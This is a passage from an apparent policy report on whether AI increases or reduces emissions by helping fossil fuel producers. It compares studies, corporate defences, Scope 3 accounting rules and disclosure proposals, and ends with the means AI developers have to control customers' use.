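The researchers ran 64 scenarios with different productivity gains in fossil fuels, renewables and other parts of the energy system. When fossil fuel and renewable energy companies adopted AI in parallel, emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 gigatonnes a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. The low and high figures are about what Mexico and Russia emit, respectively, according to *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions*, a Wired article republished by Grist.

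A second set of figures covers the fossil fuel gains alone. *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, a press release from the American advocacy group Public Citizen, puts these at 3.3 to 13.3 times the current emissions of data centers. Some news reports, including one by Inside Climate News, mistakenly apply this multiple to the net increase. Data centers emit about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, so 13.3 times that is 2.4 gigatonnes, well above the top of the net range.

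If the study used 180 million tonnes for data centers, the fossil fuel gains alone add about 0.6 to 2.4 gigatonnes. The net increase is 0.47 to 1.8 gigatonnes, so AI's help for renewables offset only about a fifth to a quarter of those added emissions.

Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in scenarios where the fossil fuel gains were zero (Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*). This result depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. They also calculated that emissions would stay level if AI improved renewables four to five times as much as it improved oil and gas, so a larger advantage for renewables should reduce emissions even if oil companies gained something. Presumably none of the 64 scenarios gave renewables so large an advantage. The result therefore does not mean that any use of AI by oil companies must raise total emissions.

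### Why the size of the fossil fuel sector matters

Fossil fuels still supply about 80% of the world's primary energy, which is the energy in fuels and natural sources before conversion into electricity or motion. The same percentage gain therefore adds much more fossil energy than renewable energy.

Suppose the world uses 100 units of energy, 80 from fossil fuels and 20 from everything else, and AI leads both groups to supply 1% more. Fossil fuels grow by 0.8 units and the rest by 0.2, so even if each extra unit of clean energy replaced a unit of fossil energy, fossil fuel use would still rise by 0.6 units. Clean sources would have to grow by 4%, four times the percentage growth in fossil fuels, to cancel the increase. This ratio is close to the study's "four to five times", although its model is far more complicated and the 20 units here include nuclear power, hydropower and other sources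 as well as wind and solar.

*The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026) reports a second reason from Holly Alpine, which is that much of what slows renewable energy is not technical. A developer may use AI to design a better wind farm and still wait years for a permit, whereas an oil company that already has its permits can use better drilling software immediately.

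Fossil fuels' size advantage should shrink as renewables grow. If clean sources supplied 40 of the 100 units, a gain of only 1.5% in clean energy would cancel a 1% gain in fossil fuels. An estimate based on today's energy system could therefore become too pessimistic. But oil and gas companies are using AI now, and CO2 from the fuel they sell this decade will stay in the air long after the energy mix has changed.

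### Where the productivity gains come from

The size of the result depends mainly on the gains the researchers put into the model. For fossil fuels, they used oil and gas companies' reports of what AI had achieved. Such reports are often hard to check. One example is ADNOC's claim that AI was helping to halve its unplanned shutdowns. Peer reviewers can judge whether a model suits the question, but they can't easily verify the savings an oil company reports.

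Holly Alpine replied that the evidence is better for fossil fuels than for renewables. She told the Guardian that oil companies already use AI on a large scale under real contracts, while renewable energy projects are mostly pilots or academic studies (TechFinitive's *AI is great for renewable energy*). If she is right, assuming equal adoption favors renewables. However, the study uses International Energy Agency projections for 2035, and many of today's pilots could be in ordinary use by then.

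Other estimates allow a rough check on the inputs. With the invented responses from the earlier example, fossil fuel costs would have to fall by about 7% to produce an extra 0.6 gigatonnes and by about 29% to produce 2.4. *Tackling “AI against sustainability”* (2026) cites industry analysis suggesting that AI and other digital tools can cut upstream costs by 10% to 20%. IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could reduce the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by about 30%. Drilling is only part of the cost of oil, though, and the price drivers pay for fuel includes more than the cost of extraction.

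The consultancy Rystad Energy expects digital technology and AI to be worth nearly $500 billion to oil and gas producers from 2026 to 2030, Common Dreams reports. That is about $100 billion a year, or less than $3 for each barrel of oil the world produces, and less still if some of the value comes from gas. This gain would fit the low end of the study's range better than the high end, which seems possible only if AI cuts costs as much as its most enthusiastic supporters expect and the savings reach buyers.

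Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Wired that its conclusions seemed solid and called it "a credible attempt". He added that nobody yet knows for sure how AI's effects on cooling data centers and extracting fossil fuels balance out.

### Clean-energy breakthroughs and the oil industry's objection

The model does not include an estimate of how much AI might speed up inventions such as fusion power or batteries that store electricity for days. This omission is important if AI's main climate benefit will come from research. AI has recently solved famous problems in mathematics, so it could plausibly help with battery materials. A cheap new battery could change the comparison much more than better forecasts for existing wind farms.

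Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the team, told Axios, "There is a lot of AI dreaming out there". He did not know how anyone could anticipate and model such a breakthrough. That is a fair reason to leave breakthroughs out of an estimate, though they may still happen. They would also take time to affect emissions. A new battery, for example, has to be tested, factories have to be built to make it, and it has to be installed before it replaces any fuel.

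Brian Janous, who used to work with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now runs a data center developer, expects clean technology to win out over fossil fuels anyway and would rather focus on using AI to help it. But cheaper oil and gas could delay that, and the emissions released during the delay would still add to warming.

The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil industry trade group, rejects the idea that producing more energy conflicts with lowering emissions. Its spokesperson, Andrea Woods, said the American industry was doing both through better technology and operations. That can be true of emissions from production, but the August study also includes the CO2 from burning the fuel.

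The researchers accept part of the industry's point, writing in a passage quoted by Common Dreams that AI in the fossil fuel sector can also avoid emissions, for example by detecting methane leaks or making power plants more efficient. Their main result is in tonnes of CO2, so it may count little or none of the methane avoided. To offset the warming over 20 years from their low estimate of 0.47 gigatonnes, AI would have to prevent nearly 6 million tonnes of methane emissions a year, and about 22 million for the high estimate. The 46 large sources that stopped or cut their emissions after UNEP's alerts had emitted roughly 1.3 million tonnes of methane altogether.

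### The 2025 estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 gigatonnes

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) examined how much AI could reduce emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars and other light vehicles, which together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The team came from the London School of Economics and Systemiq, a climate consultancy.

They did not model the whole economy. Instead, they estimated how quickly people would adopt particular low-carbon products. New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. The researchers placed each product on such a curve using a score:

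score = *w*₁ × affordability + *w*₂ × attractiveness + *w*₃ × accessibility

Each quality gets a rating from −2 to 2, and the weights, *w*, differ between sectors. For example, if attractiveness has a weight of 0.3 and AI raises a meat substitute's rating for it from 0 to 1, the product's score rises by 0.3, and the curve shows how much more of it people would buy. The researchers judged what the ratings would be in 2035 with and without AI, so the estimated effect of AI on sales depends on expert judgement about products that don't exist yet.

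| Sector | Main effect of AI by 2035 | Cut in emissions, gigatonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | More output from existing solar and wind plants | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Tastier and cheaper alternative proteins | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Light vehicles | More shared trips and more electric cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

More than half of the 5.4 gigatonnes comes from food. To reach that amount, alternative proteins would have to gain 27% to 50% of the market, compared with about 8% to 14% without AI, and match the price of every kind of ordinary meat and dairy product. That could happen, but it would require a remarkable change in diets in less than a decade.

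The saving in electricity depends on AI increasing the output of solar and wind plants by up to 20%. Forecasting doesn't increase the amount of wind, so the gain has to come from things like fewer breakdowns and less wasted electricity. Stern and colleagues expected AI to have very little effect on how many solar and wind plants companies build, because these are already cheap and attractive. This partly supports the August study, which also questions whether AI can do much to speed up construction.

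The 2025 study concludes that the emissions savings it estimates are larger than the extra 0.4 to 1.6 gigatonnes from data centers. It deliberately leaves out AI's effects on high-emission industries. It also leaves out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because efficiency has made it cheaper. The comparison can therefore show that the savings from AI's climate uses might exceed the emissions from its electricity use, but not that AI as a whole lowers emissions.

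The total could also be too low, because the researchers left out savings outside the three sectors and the ways progress in one sector could help another. Other researchers would find the total hard to check because Systemiq does not publish its data.

AI suppliers had commissioned similar estimates before. According to Stern and colleagues, Microsoft and the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could cut emissions by 1.5% to 4% by 2030, and Google and Boston Consulting Group estimated 5% to 10%. Neither estimate was peer-reviewed or published with its full methods. Microsoft and Google both sold AI to oil producers at some point in the years around these reports, so it matters whether an estimate counts those customers as well as the ones using AI to cut emissions.

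### The International Energy Agency's estimate

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made a more cautious estimate in 2025. It looked at existing AI applications, such as software that adjusts a building's heating, chooses better routes for lorries or improves the fuel mix in a cement plant. If these spread widely through industry, transport and buildings, they could cut emissions by 1.4 gigatonnes in 2035 (IEA's *AI and climate change*). That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

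The saving would be about four times the emissions of all data centers in the IEA's main projection for 2035, and three times those in its projection for very rapid growth. But the IEA presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast. It warns that there is "no momentum" to ensure such wide adoption, and that the effect could be marginal without better access to data, digital equipment and skilled staff. Some savings could also disappear if, for example, self-driving cars drew passengers away from trains and buses.

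A newer IEA report reaches a similar conclusion. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* (2026) reports that the energy sector is struggling to adopt AI fast enough to keep up with data center growth. In an article for RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, IEA analysts wrote that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to companies focused on AI. They thought people had exaggerated both the fear that AI would greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that AI alone would solve it.

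The IEA knew that AI also helps oil producers. It estimated that AI could cut the cost of a new deepwater project by up to 10%, according to Oil Review Middle East's *Transforming oil and gas operations with AI*, and add 5% to recoverable oil and gas reserves, according to TechFinitive, citing the Guardian. But Roussilhe and colleagues point out that the IEA gave the subject only a brief section and left any added emissions out of its calculation. The judgement that fears about AI's climate effect are exaggerated therefore rests mostly on data centers' electricity use.

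### Combining the estimates

| | August 2026 study | Stern and colleagues | IEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What happens if AI helps both fossil fuels and renewables? | How much could AI speed up low-carbon products? | How much could existing AI applications save? |
| Sectors | Energy production, within a model of the world economy | Electricity, meat and dairy, light vehicles | Industry, transport and buildings |
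| Assumed adoption | None to heavy; equal on both sides for the main result | Ambitious or highly ambitious by 2035 | Widespread by 2035 |
| Extra fossil fuel production | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Clean-technology breakthroughs | Left out | Some, such as better batteries and proteins | Left out |
| Change in emissions, gigatonnes a year | +0.47 to +1.8 | −3.2 to −5.4 | −1.4 |

These numbers can't simply be added together, because the studies overlap and use different baselines. For example, the August study and the 2025 study both count improvements to renewable electricity. The IEA's estimated savings overlap less with the August study, so adding those two gives at least a rough idea of the net effect.

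The August study does not count the electricity that AI uses. In the IEA's main projection, data centers emit about 0.35 gigatonnes in 2035, although some of that comes from computing unrelated to AI. Adding this to the study's net increase gives a total increase of 0.82 to 2.15 gigatonnes. If the world achieved all of the IEA's 1.4 gigatonnes of savings, the result would range from a cut of about 0.6 gigatonnes to a rise of about 0.75 gigatonnes.

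At the low end of the range, the world would need to achieve almost 60% of the IEA's estimated savings to offset the added emissions, and at the high end even achieving all of them would not be enough. The net effect depends on how fast each group of customers adopts AI, and the evidence suggests that oil companies are ahead. Factories and building owners might catch up, and a carbon price would give them a reason to do so while making extra oil less profitable.

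### Emissions from faster economic growth

All three estimates focus on particular uses of AI. If AI also makes the whole economy grow faster, people will buy more goods and travel more, and emissions could rise even if no oil company used AI.

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) studied AI's net effect on emissions using DICE, a well-known model that links economic growth, emissions, warming and the damage warming causes. They added AI as a separate sector that uses a lot of energy, raises productivity, automates work and helps societies adapt to a warmer climate. In one scenario, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and telecommunications did. In the other, it resembles a new industrial revolution, with income per person growing by 4.1% a year in 2100.

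With weak climate policy, the first version adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the second adds 0.8°C, bringing total warming to 4.2°C. To cancel its own emissions, AI would have to reduce the carbon released per unit of economic output by about 28% in the first version and 90% in the second. The researchers consider the second unrealistic.

Policy makes a large difference in their model. With weak policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first version and a quarter in the second. With the model's optimal carbon tax, they cancel less than 4% in the first version and just over 1% in the second.

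This is separate evidence that AI could raise emissions, but it doesn't confirm the August study's explanation. The model has no separate energy sector, so it cannot show whether AI helps oil more than wind. Its results also depend on guesses about growth over 75 years, but warming still rises with a smaller economic boost. If AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C, according to a press release from MIT Sloan (2026).

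### A trillion more barrels of oil

The largest figure in this debate is an estimate of recoverable oil. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie used an AI tool called Analogues to study more than 35,000 existing fields. One of its analysts told AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, that optimising recovery from these fields could yield an additional 470 billion to more than a trillion barrels.

In *Counting own goals*, Roussilhe and colleagues calculated the emissions that would result from this. Spread over the years to 2050, the extra oil comes to 18 to 38 billion barrels a year. At 0.43 tonnes of CO2 a barrel, it would add 7.8 to 16.6 gigatonnes a year, at least four times the highest net increase in the August study.

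In recent years the world has produced roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, or about 37 billion a year. The lower estimate would therefore mean raising world output by half, and the higher one doubling it. For comparison, burning coal, oil and gas released about 35 gigatonnes of CO2 worldwide in 2024.

If demand responded as in the earlier example, the price of oil would have to fall by more than 60% for buyers to take an extra 18 billion barrels a year, and by more than 80% for them to take an extra 38 billion. At those prices, many of the extra barrels would not be worth extracting unless AI reduced their costs almost as much. The formula is unreliable for changes this large, but it shows why companies would not sell every extra barrel they could recover.

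Andrew Latham, a senior vice president at Wood Mackenzie, similarly said in Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* (2025) that the world already has "ample oil resources to meet any likely demand scenario". According to the article, Wood Mackenzie expects demand to fall by 2050, but more slowly than production from existing fields under current plans. Better recovery could fill part of that gap. Much of the extra oil would then replace oil from fields that companies would otherwise have to find and develop, so total consumption would rise by much less than the amount of extra oil recovered.

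AI also can't be credited with all of this oil. Wood Mackenzie used AI to find fields that could produce more, but extracting the oil would depend on efficiency gains and better production practices, and a company can copy a more successful field's drilling methods without AI. Roussilhe and colleagues themselves call the resulting emissions estimates "unrealistic, or even absurd", and included them to show how much the industry now hopes to gain from AI.

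Goldman Sachs' estimate for the United States is much smaller. IET reports that AI could increase the country's recoverable oil reserves by 8% to 20%, or 10 to 30 billion barrels. If companies produced all the extra oil over 25 years, burning it would release about 0.2 to 0.5 gigatonnes of CO2 a year, without subtracting emissions from any oil it displaced.

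## How companies defend serving both sides, and who answers for the emissions

Technology companies that sell AI to oil producers mainly defend the sales by arguing that oil companies need technology to change, that the tools make production cleaner, and that the world still needs oil. Their defenders add that another supplier would do the work anyway. Corporate emissions accounting rules largely leave open who is responsible for the resulting emissions, since a software supplier does not have to count emissions from the extra oil its customers produce.

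### Helping oil companies change

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made the best-known case for working with oil companies. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that when an employee challenged the contracts in September 2019, Nadella said oil executives no longer denied climate change and wanted regulation and carbon pricing. He thought the way to help was to give their companies a "productivity boost so they can help themselves and help the world", according to reddmonitor. After Microsoft's carbon-negative pledge in January 2020, he said fossil fuel companies would take part in the energy transition and were "committing a lot of dollars to new innovations" (Business Insider's *Satya Nadella explains Microsoft's plan to become carbon negative will follow facts*). Jeff Bezos defended Amazon's oil business in similar terms, saying "we need to help them instead of vilify them."

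This defense has some merit because oil companies have money, engineers who can build at sea, and knowledge of rock that is useful for storing CO2. A supplier can sell them tools for that work only if it keeps working with them. Microsoft also planned to help its oil customers with clean energy programs and said it would lobby for national carbon pricing, according to a June 2020 Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral.

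Nothing requires producers to spend the productivity gains on clean energy, which is the weak point of this defense. Barclays analysts estimated that digital services could save oil and gas producers $150 billion a year, according to Grist and Drilled. Producers will usually spend their savings where they expect the highest return, which may well be another oil field. Drew Wilkinson, who helped found Microsoft's employee sustainability group, said the company's work was really helping customers "find and extract and burn more oil". In an essay for Fortune (2024), Holly Alpine wrote that fossil fuel companies had become some of the largest users of Microsoft's cloud and AI over the previous four years. This shows that the business grew, but not how the customers would have invested without Microsoft's tools.

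Microsoft could test the argument by checking whether its oil customers put a larger share of their investment into low-carbon energy after signing with it. It could also make its engineers' help depend on that share. Its 2022 rules require only that these customers have a net zero target.

### Cleaner barrels

In 2019 Microsoft told the Los Angeles Times that it was "focused on helping companies of all kinds become more efficient, including energy companies". Nadella has argued that an oil company reduces its footprint just by moving its computing to the cloud. Aseem Prakash, who directs the Center for Environmental Politics at the University of Washington, agreed that this could help, because a cloud company runs its servers more efficiently.

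If a barrel of oil will be produced anyway, it is better to produce it with fewer emissions. But a small rise in output can cancel a large gain in efficiency, and moving to the cloud reduces emissions very little. Suppose an oil company's own computers cause 35,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and the move halves that. Burning about 110 extra barrels of oil a day would offset that cut. ExxonMobil hoped to get up to 50,000 extra barrels a day from its Permian project.

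This defence works well for tools that save fuel or stop leaks without raising output, like the diesel optimiser tested on the platform off Scotland. If a tool also helps produce more oil, the supplier would need to show that total emissions fell, including those from burning the oil.

### The world still needs oil

In October 2019 Nadella said that nobody could stop producing oil tomorrow "because the world would stop". Prakash did not want the fossil fuel industry to collapse either, and hoped for "a soft landing". A sudden shortage would raise the cost of food, heating and transport, which would hurt poor households most, and it could turn voters against climate policy. Old fields produce less each year, so the world will need some investment in oil even while demand is falling.

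But the world can need oil without needing every tool that produces more of it. ExxonMobil's 50,000 barrels would be about 0.05% of the oil the world uses each day, so Microsoft could have refused to help without causing a shortage. A company also contradicts itself if it argues both that its refusal would hurt oil users and that a rival would immediately take its place.

Nadella was partly answering employees who seemed to want Microsoft to stop serving the oil industry altogether. Some had carried signs reading "No Azure for Oil" at a protest in September 2019. In the 2021 memo, staff asked only for an end to custom tools for increasing extraction, a much narrower demand that Nadella's point about the world stopping does not address.

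### If another supplier would step in

The substitution argument is that refusing a customer changes little because another supplier will serve it. Nadella came close to making this argument when he asked who would benefit if Microsoft stopped working with oil companies and answered, "Nobody benefits." The argument has some factual support. XTO, for example, considered several cloud providers before choosing Microsoft.

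An invented example shows how much a refusal might still achieve. A tool would add 50,000 barrels a day to an oil company's output. If its supplier refuses the contract, rivals replace 90% of the tool's effect, so the company produces 5,000 barrels a day less than it would have. The price of oil then rises slightly, and other producers make up half of the missing oil. World production ends up 2,500 barrels a day lower:

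effect of refusing = 50,000 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5) = 2,500

Burning that much oil would release about 390,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. The result depends heavily on the two percentages, and nobody knows either of them well.

| Share of the tool's effect that rivals replace | Share of the missing oil that other producers make up | Fall in world output, barrels a day | CO2 avoided, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
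| 90% | 50% | 2,500 | 390,000 |
| 99% | 50% | 250 | 39,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 12,500 | 2.0 million |
| 90% | 80% | 1,000 | 160,000 |
| 90% | 20% | 4,000 | 630,000 |
| 0% | 50% | 25,000 | 3.9 million |

The range from 20% to 80% for other producers, which matches the one Greenpeace used in 2020, changes the result by a factor of four. The share that rivals replace can matter much more. If it is 99% instead of 90%, the effect of refusing is ten times smaller. A supplier that uses the substitution argument therefore needs good evidence of how much its rivals would replace, not just that they exist. Rivals could probably replace nearly all of an ordinary cloud service, but a model that took a specialised team years to build may have no close substitute.

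The refusal would also reduce production if a rival could match the tool completely but needed a year to build it. The reduction over that year would equal 2,500 barrels a day for ten years, though much of that oil would only be produced later.

Refusing to sell AI tools for fossil fuel extraction could be a reasonable way to spend money on the climate, even if rivals mostly undid the effect. If the supplier gave up $20 million a year in profit to avoid 390,000 tonnes of CO2, it would pay about $51 a tonne. That is more than the $20 a tonne Microsoft hoped to pay for carbon removal in 2020, but less than the $250 to $1,000 a tonne it cost at the time to remove CO2 from the air with machines.

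A supplier should also apply the same test to its climate projects. If another company would have built a similar tool for finding methane leaks, the supplier can claim only a small part of the credit for the repairs. It can't fairly assume that a rival would have sold the same drilling software but that no one else would have built the leak detector.

### When all suppliers refuse

The result changes when all suppliers refuse, because no rival is left to step in. The oil company's own staff could still build the tool, as XTO and ExxonMobil's Bakken engineers did with their systems. If they recreated 40% of its effect and other producers again made up half of the missing oil, world output would fall by 15,000 barrels a day, six times the effect of one supplier refusing alone. Each supplier could truthfully say that its own refusal would achieve little, even though a joint refusal could have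 a large effect.

A joint refusal is hard to organise because competitors who agree not to serve a group of customers may break competition law, and any supplier that stays out of the agreement gains business. Google's 2020 promise did not lead to a joint refusal. Amazon set no such limit, and Microsoft's 2022 rules were weaker.

A government rule for all suppliers would solve both problems within its territory. An oil company could still buy from abroad, so a European rule might stop Mistral but not a supplier in China or the United States. The rule would have a larger effect if it covered the countries where the most capable suppliers work.

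### Responsibility when a refusal changes nothing

Even if refusing a contract would change nothing because a rival has an identical tool ready, a supplier that accepts it has still built the tool, known its purpose and taken the money. Most people would blame a locksmith who opened a house for a burglar, even if another locksmith was available. Oil production is legal and useful, so an AI supplier has a much better defence than the locksmith, but that defence has to rest on the value of the oil rather than the availability of other suppliers. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harmful tool as long as several companies were willing to build it.

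Microsoft's employees took a similar position in their 2021 memo: "We believe we must hold ourselves accountable for the enabled emissions of our technology." Microsoft had pledged to become carbon negative. Customers and investors who believed that pledge had reason to care that its engineers were helping to extract fossil fuels, whether or not a competitor would have done the same.

The opposing view is that responsibility lies with the people who make the main decisions. Oil companies choose to drill, consumers burn the fuel, and governments grant the licences and set the taxes. Vivek Chidambaram, an energy consultant at Accenture, told the Los Angeles Times that data "can be used in many ways" and that what matters is how people use it. Samuel Dotson, an energy modeler at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Scotten that solving climate change is more a political and economic problem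 than an engineering one. Dotson was criticising hopes that AI will solve climate change, but his remark also supports leaving decisions about how much oil is produced to governments. Microsoft was not elected to make those decisions. Holding software suppliers responsible for the oil might also mean holding steelmakers and oil-platform caterers responsible.

This is a good reason to put most of the responsibility on producers and governments, but the supplier still has some, because several parties can be responsible for the same result. It seems fair to hold a supplier more responsible the more closely its work is tied to extra oil. Mistral's staff will help build models specifically to find and develop reservoirs, so their work is tied to the oil much more closely than that of a company selling the same drillers spreadsheet software.

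### What Scope 3 covers

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol when they calculate their emissions. The protocol's Scope 3 covers emissions elsewhere in a company's value chain. Since 2011 it has had 15 categories, including purchased goods, business travel, investments and the use of products sold.

One tonne of CO2 can appear in several companies' accounts. When a delivery firm burns a litre of diesel, the CO2 is Scope 1 for the firm and Scope 3 for the oil company that sold the fuel. If a software supplier also counted that CO2, the oil company's figure would stay the same. The accounts show which emissions each company is connected to, but do not divide the blame among the companies.

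According to TechCentral, Microsoft in 2020 counted the electricity people use playing on its Xbox consoles, but not its oil customers' use of its software for drilling and exploration. There is a logic to this, because a console is Microsoft's product and uses electricity itself, while drilling software helps another company make a different product. The emissions from burning that product belong in the oil company's Scope 3.

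The current standard recommends, but does not require, that companies report any other value chain emissions separately. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress update published in March, acknowledges a "gray area" around companies that earn money from activities they neither own nor buy. One example is a broker who arranges the sale of a fossil fuel shipment and has no clear place to record the emissions.

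### The proposed Category 16

The March draft adds a Category 16 for such cases, which it calls "facilitated activities". The reporting company's services, products or infrastructure must enable, start or influence the activity, and the company must earn recorded income from it without owning or operating it.

Microsoft's work for XTO probably meets these conditions. XTO owned the wells, Microsoft's cloud influenced how XTO ran them, and Microsoft earned fees. The fee apparently need not rise with the customer's sales, because the draft also lists advertising whose price does not depend on results. That would weaken any objection from Microsoft that XTO paid for computing and not for oil. The category also includes software licences, and a company that chooses to report them should count the emissions of the activities they make possible.

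Under the draft, reporting is optional for everything in Category 16 except the distribution of fuel and energy. A pipeline company that never owns the oil it carries would have to report the emissions from burning it, while an AI company that helped find the same oil could leave them out.

According to a GHG Protocol slide (2025), 80% of the members of the group working on this part of the standard wanted to require companies to report facilitated emissions in some form. The later draft made this reporting optional because the category was new and the calculations were complex. An earlier option would have required reporting only from companies that earn more than, for example, 20% of their income from such activities. Microsoft and Google's oil business would almost certainly have fallen below that level, since the digital sector as a whole makes about 2% of its sales to oil and gas. AIQ,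 which specialises in AI for the energy industry, might have exceeded it.

The GHG Protocol does not provide a calculation method for most of the category, and the choice of method could change the result greatly. The draft recommends counting the full emissions of the facilitated activity. If that activity were all of XTO's planned production of a million barrels a day, Microsoft would report about 157 million tonnes of CO2 a year from burning the oil, ten times its reported emissions for 2024. If it were only the extra 50,000 barrels a day, Microsoft would report 7.8 million tonnes.

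The draft also lets a company publish a separate figure based on its economic share of the activity. If Microsoft's fees made up 0.1% of the money spent on the field (an invented share), that figure would be about 157,000 tonnes. Of these calculations, only the one for the extra barrels estimates enabled emissions.

The draft could still lead to stronger rules. It recommends that companies report optional emissions that are relevant, for example because of their size or the company's influence over them, and any that a recognised industry standard or law requires them to report. If the software industry adopted such a standard, Microsoft would have more reason to report emissions from its customers' oil. The recommendations could change, because GHG Protocol published the draft as work in progress and planned to consult the public on a complete version later.

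### Banks, advertisers and law firms

Banks have gone furthest in counting their clients' emissions. More than 700 financial institutions, including Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, have committed to disclosure through the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials. For an ordinary investment in a company,

bank's share = amount invested ÷ (company's total equity + debt)

If a bank lends $200 million to an oil company with $4 billion of equity and debt, the bank counts 5% of the company's emissions. The March draft would require Scope 3 reporting of most investments and include the emissions from burning the oil the company sells.

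This formula doesn't work for an AI supplier, which has no share of the oil company's capital. The formula also measures something different from enabled emissions. A bank counts its 5% whether or not the company could have borrowed elsewhere, so it can report before anyone settles the substitution argument. AI suppliers could adopt the same principle with a different way of setting their share.

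Advertising is a closer match because an advertisement, like a production optimiser, is meant to raise sales above what they would otherwise have been. Purpose Disruptors, an organisation in the advertising industry, has been developing a way to count the emissions that advertising promotes. Like ExxonMobil's software suppliers, an agency has difficulty showing how much of a rise in sales comes from its own work.

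Law firms also help oil companies without extracting any oil. *Advised Emissions* (White, 2026) examines how law firms could count the emissions of the projects they work on. The 100 American firms in one leading ranking advised on more than $2 trillion of fossil fuel transactions from 2020 to 2024. As of April 2026, no firm had published a figure for the resulting emissions. Seventeen firms have joined a group that is working on a method for counting them.

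Lawyers have a stronger claim to neutrality than software suppliers. In the traditional view, lawyers should pursue a client's lawful aims without judging them and should not be blamed for those aims. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views. Critics of advised emissions fear that counting them would lead people to identify lawyers with their clients and make it harder for clients seen as "bad" to find representation.

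White replies that American lawyers have no enforceable duty to take any particular civil client, and that large firms already turn away people who cannot afford their fees. Firms also specialise for business reasons, and few people object. A firm could therefore disclose its advised emissions, or take on fewer oil projects, without giving up its duty to the clients it accepts. Some of the scholars White cites go further. Deborah Rhode, for example, thought lawyers should answer personally for the moral effects of their work.

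The 2023 guidance from the Law Society of England and Wales recognises advised emissions, meaning those linked to the matters solicitors advise on, and allows solicitors to decline work that conflicts with limiting warming to 1.5°C. AI companies have more freedom to decline work, because refusing to build a custom drilling model does not limit anyone's access to justice. An AI company could refuse to build one and still serve its existing oil customers properly.

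### Proposals for disclosure

*Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, a paper from June 2026, proposes that AI companies report the environmental effects of how their customers use AI, mainly through stricter rules on Scope 3 emissions, including those that occur after a sale. If every supplier had to report, disclosing its oil business would not put a company at a disadvantage. The paper also calls for public access to the reports and for more attention to environmental harm from the use of AI in the European Union's AI Act.

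The paper also proposes voluntary commitments. Professional bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery and industry groups such as the Partnership on AI could ask their members to account for these effects and act on them. The paper acknowledges that a commitment may be little more than marketing, but argues that it can still give employees something to hold their company to, as Microsoft's carbon-negative pledge did.

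An emissions estimate in tonnes would be the most informative disclosure and the easiest to manipulate, since a supplier could choose a favourable baseline. A company could also publish simpler facts that an auditor could check more easily, such as its revenue from upstream customers, the number of its engineers working on extraction tools, and any production gain stated in a contract. Microsoft's energy chief promised staff figures of this kind in 2022. If suppliers object that customers' production plans are confidential, they could publish totals without naming anyone.

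No law seems to clearly require an AI supplier to report the extra oil its customers produce. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* says the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive could cover such effects. White expects that California's mandatory emissions reporting could influence what law firms disclose, and it could do the same for AI companies. But as passed in 2023, the California law requires companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, so if Category 16 stays optional in the protocol, AI companies could presumably leave it out of their California reports too.

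Holly Alpine told Scotten that governments should go beyond disclosure, treat enabled emissions as a policy category of their own, and directly limit the productivity gains that AI brings to fossil fuels. Scotten reported in August 2026 that no national or international policy regulated how the oil and gas industry uses AI. The limit Alpine proposes would be hard to write, because regulators would have to separate gains due to AI from those due to better drills or more experienced crews. A carbon price would avoid that problem by making extra oil less profitable however a company produced it. Nobody would have to work out the supplier's share, but the price would have to be high enough to change what oil companies do.

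## What AI developers can control once a customer has the tool

An AI developer has seven ways to try to limit how an oil company uses its technology, from turning the customer away to cutting off its access later. Most of them work best before the customer has the tool, and several stop working if the customer runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all forbid some uses of their AI, but none of their general usage policies mentions fossil fuel extraction.

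### Seven means of control

| Means | What the developer has to know | When it can act | How the customer can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing customers | Who the buyer is and what it roughly wants | Before the sale | Buy the same model through a reseller, or buy another model |
| Declining custom work | What the tool is for | Before and during the work | Use its own engineers or another firm |
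| Contract terms | Which uses to allow and how to check them | At signing and renewal | Refuse the terms and find another supplier |
| Usage policy | What the customer is doing | When it discovers a violation | Move to a supplier without the rule |
| The model's trained behaviour | How to recognise an unwanted request from its text | In training, with effect at each request | Reword or divide the task, or use another model |
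| Monitoring | What the customer's requests contain | During or after use | Run the model where the developer can't see it |
| Withdrawing service | That the customer broke a rule, or that the contract allows it | After use has begun | Switch models and keep the work already done |

### Checks before the sale

OpenAI used to know much more about its customers' plans. Until October 2022, businesses had to submit each application and wait for approval, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Two weeks after ending the wait for approval, OpenAI also stopped requiring businesses to register their applications and began relying on automated and manual monitoring. Under the old review, OpenAI would have known that a customer was building a tool for planning wells before anyone used it. Reviewing every small customer is slow, but large oil companies are few and usually negotiate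 individual contracts.

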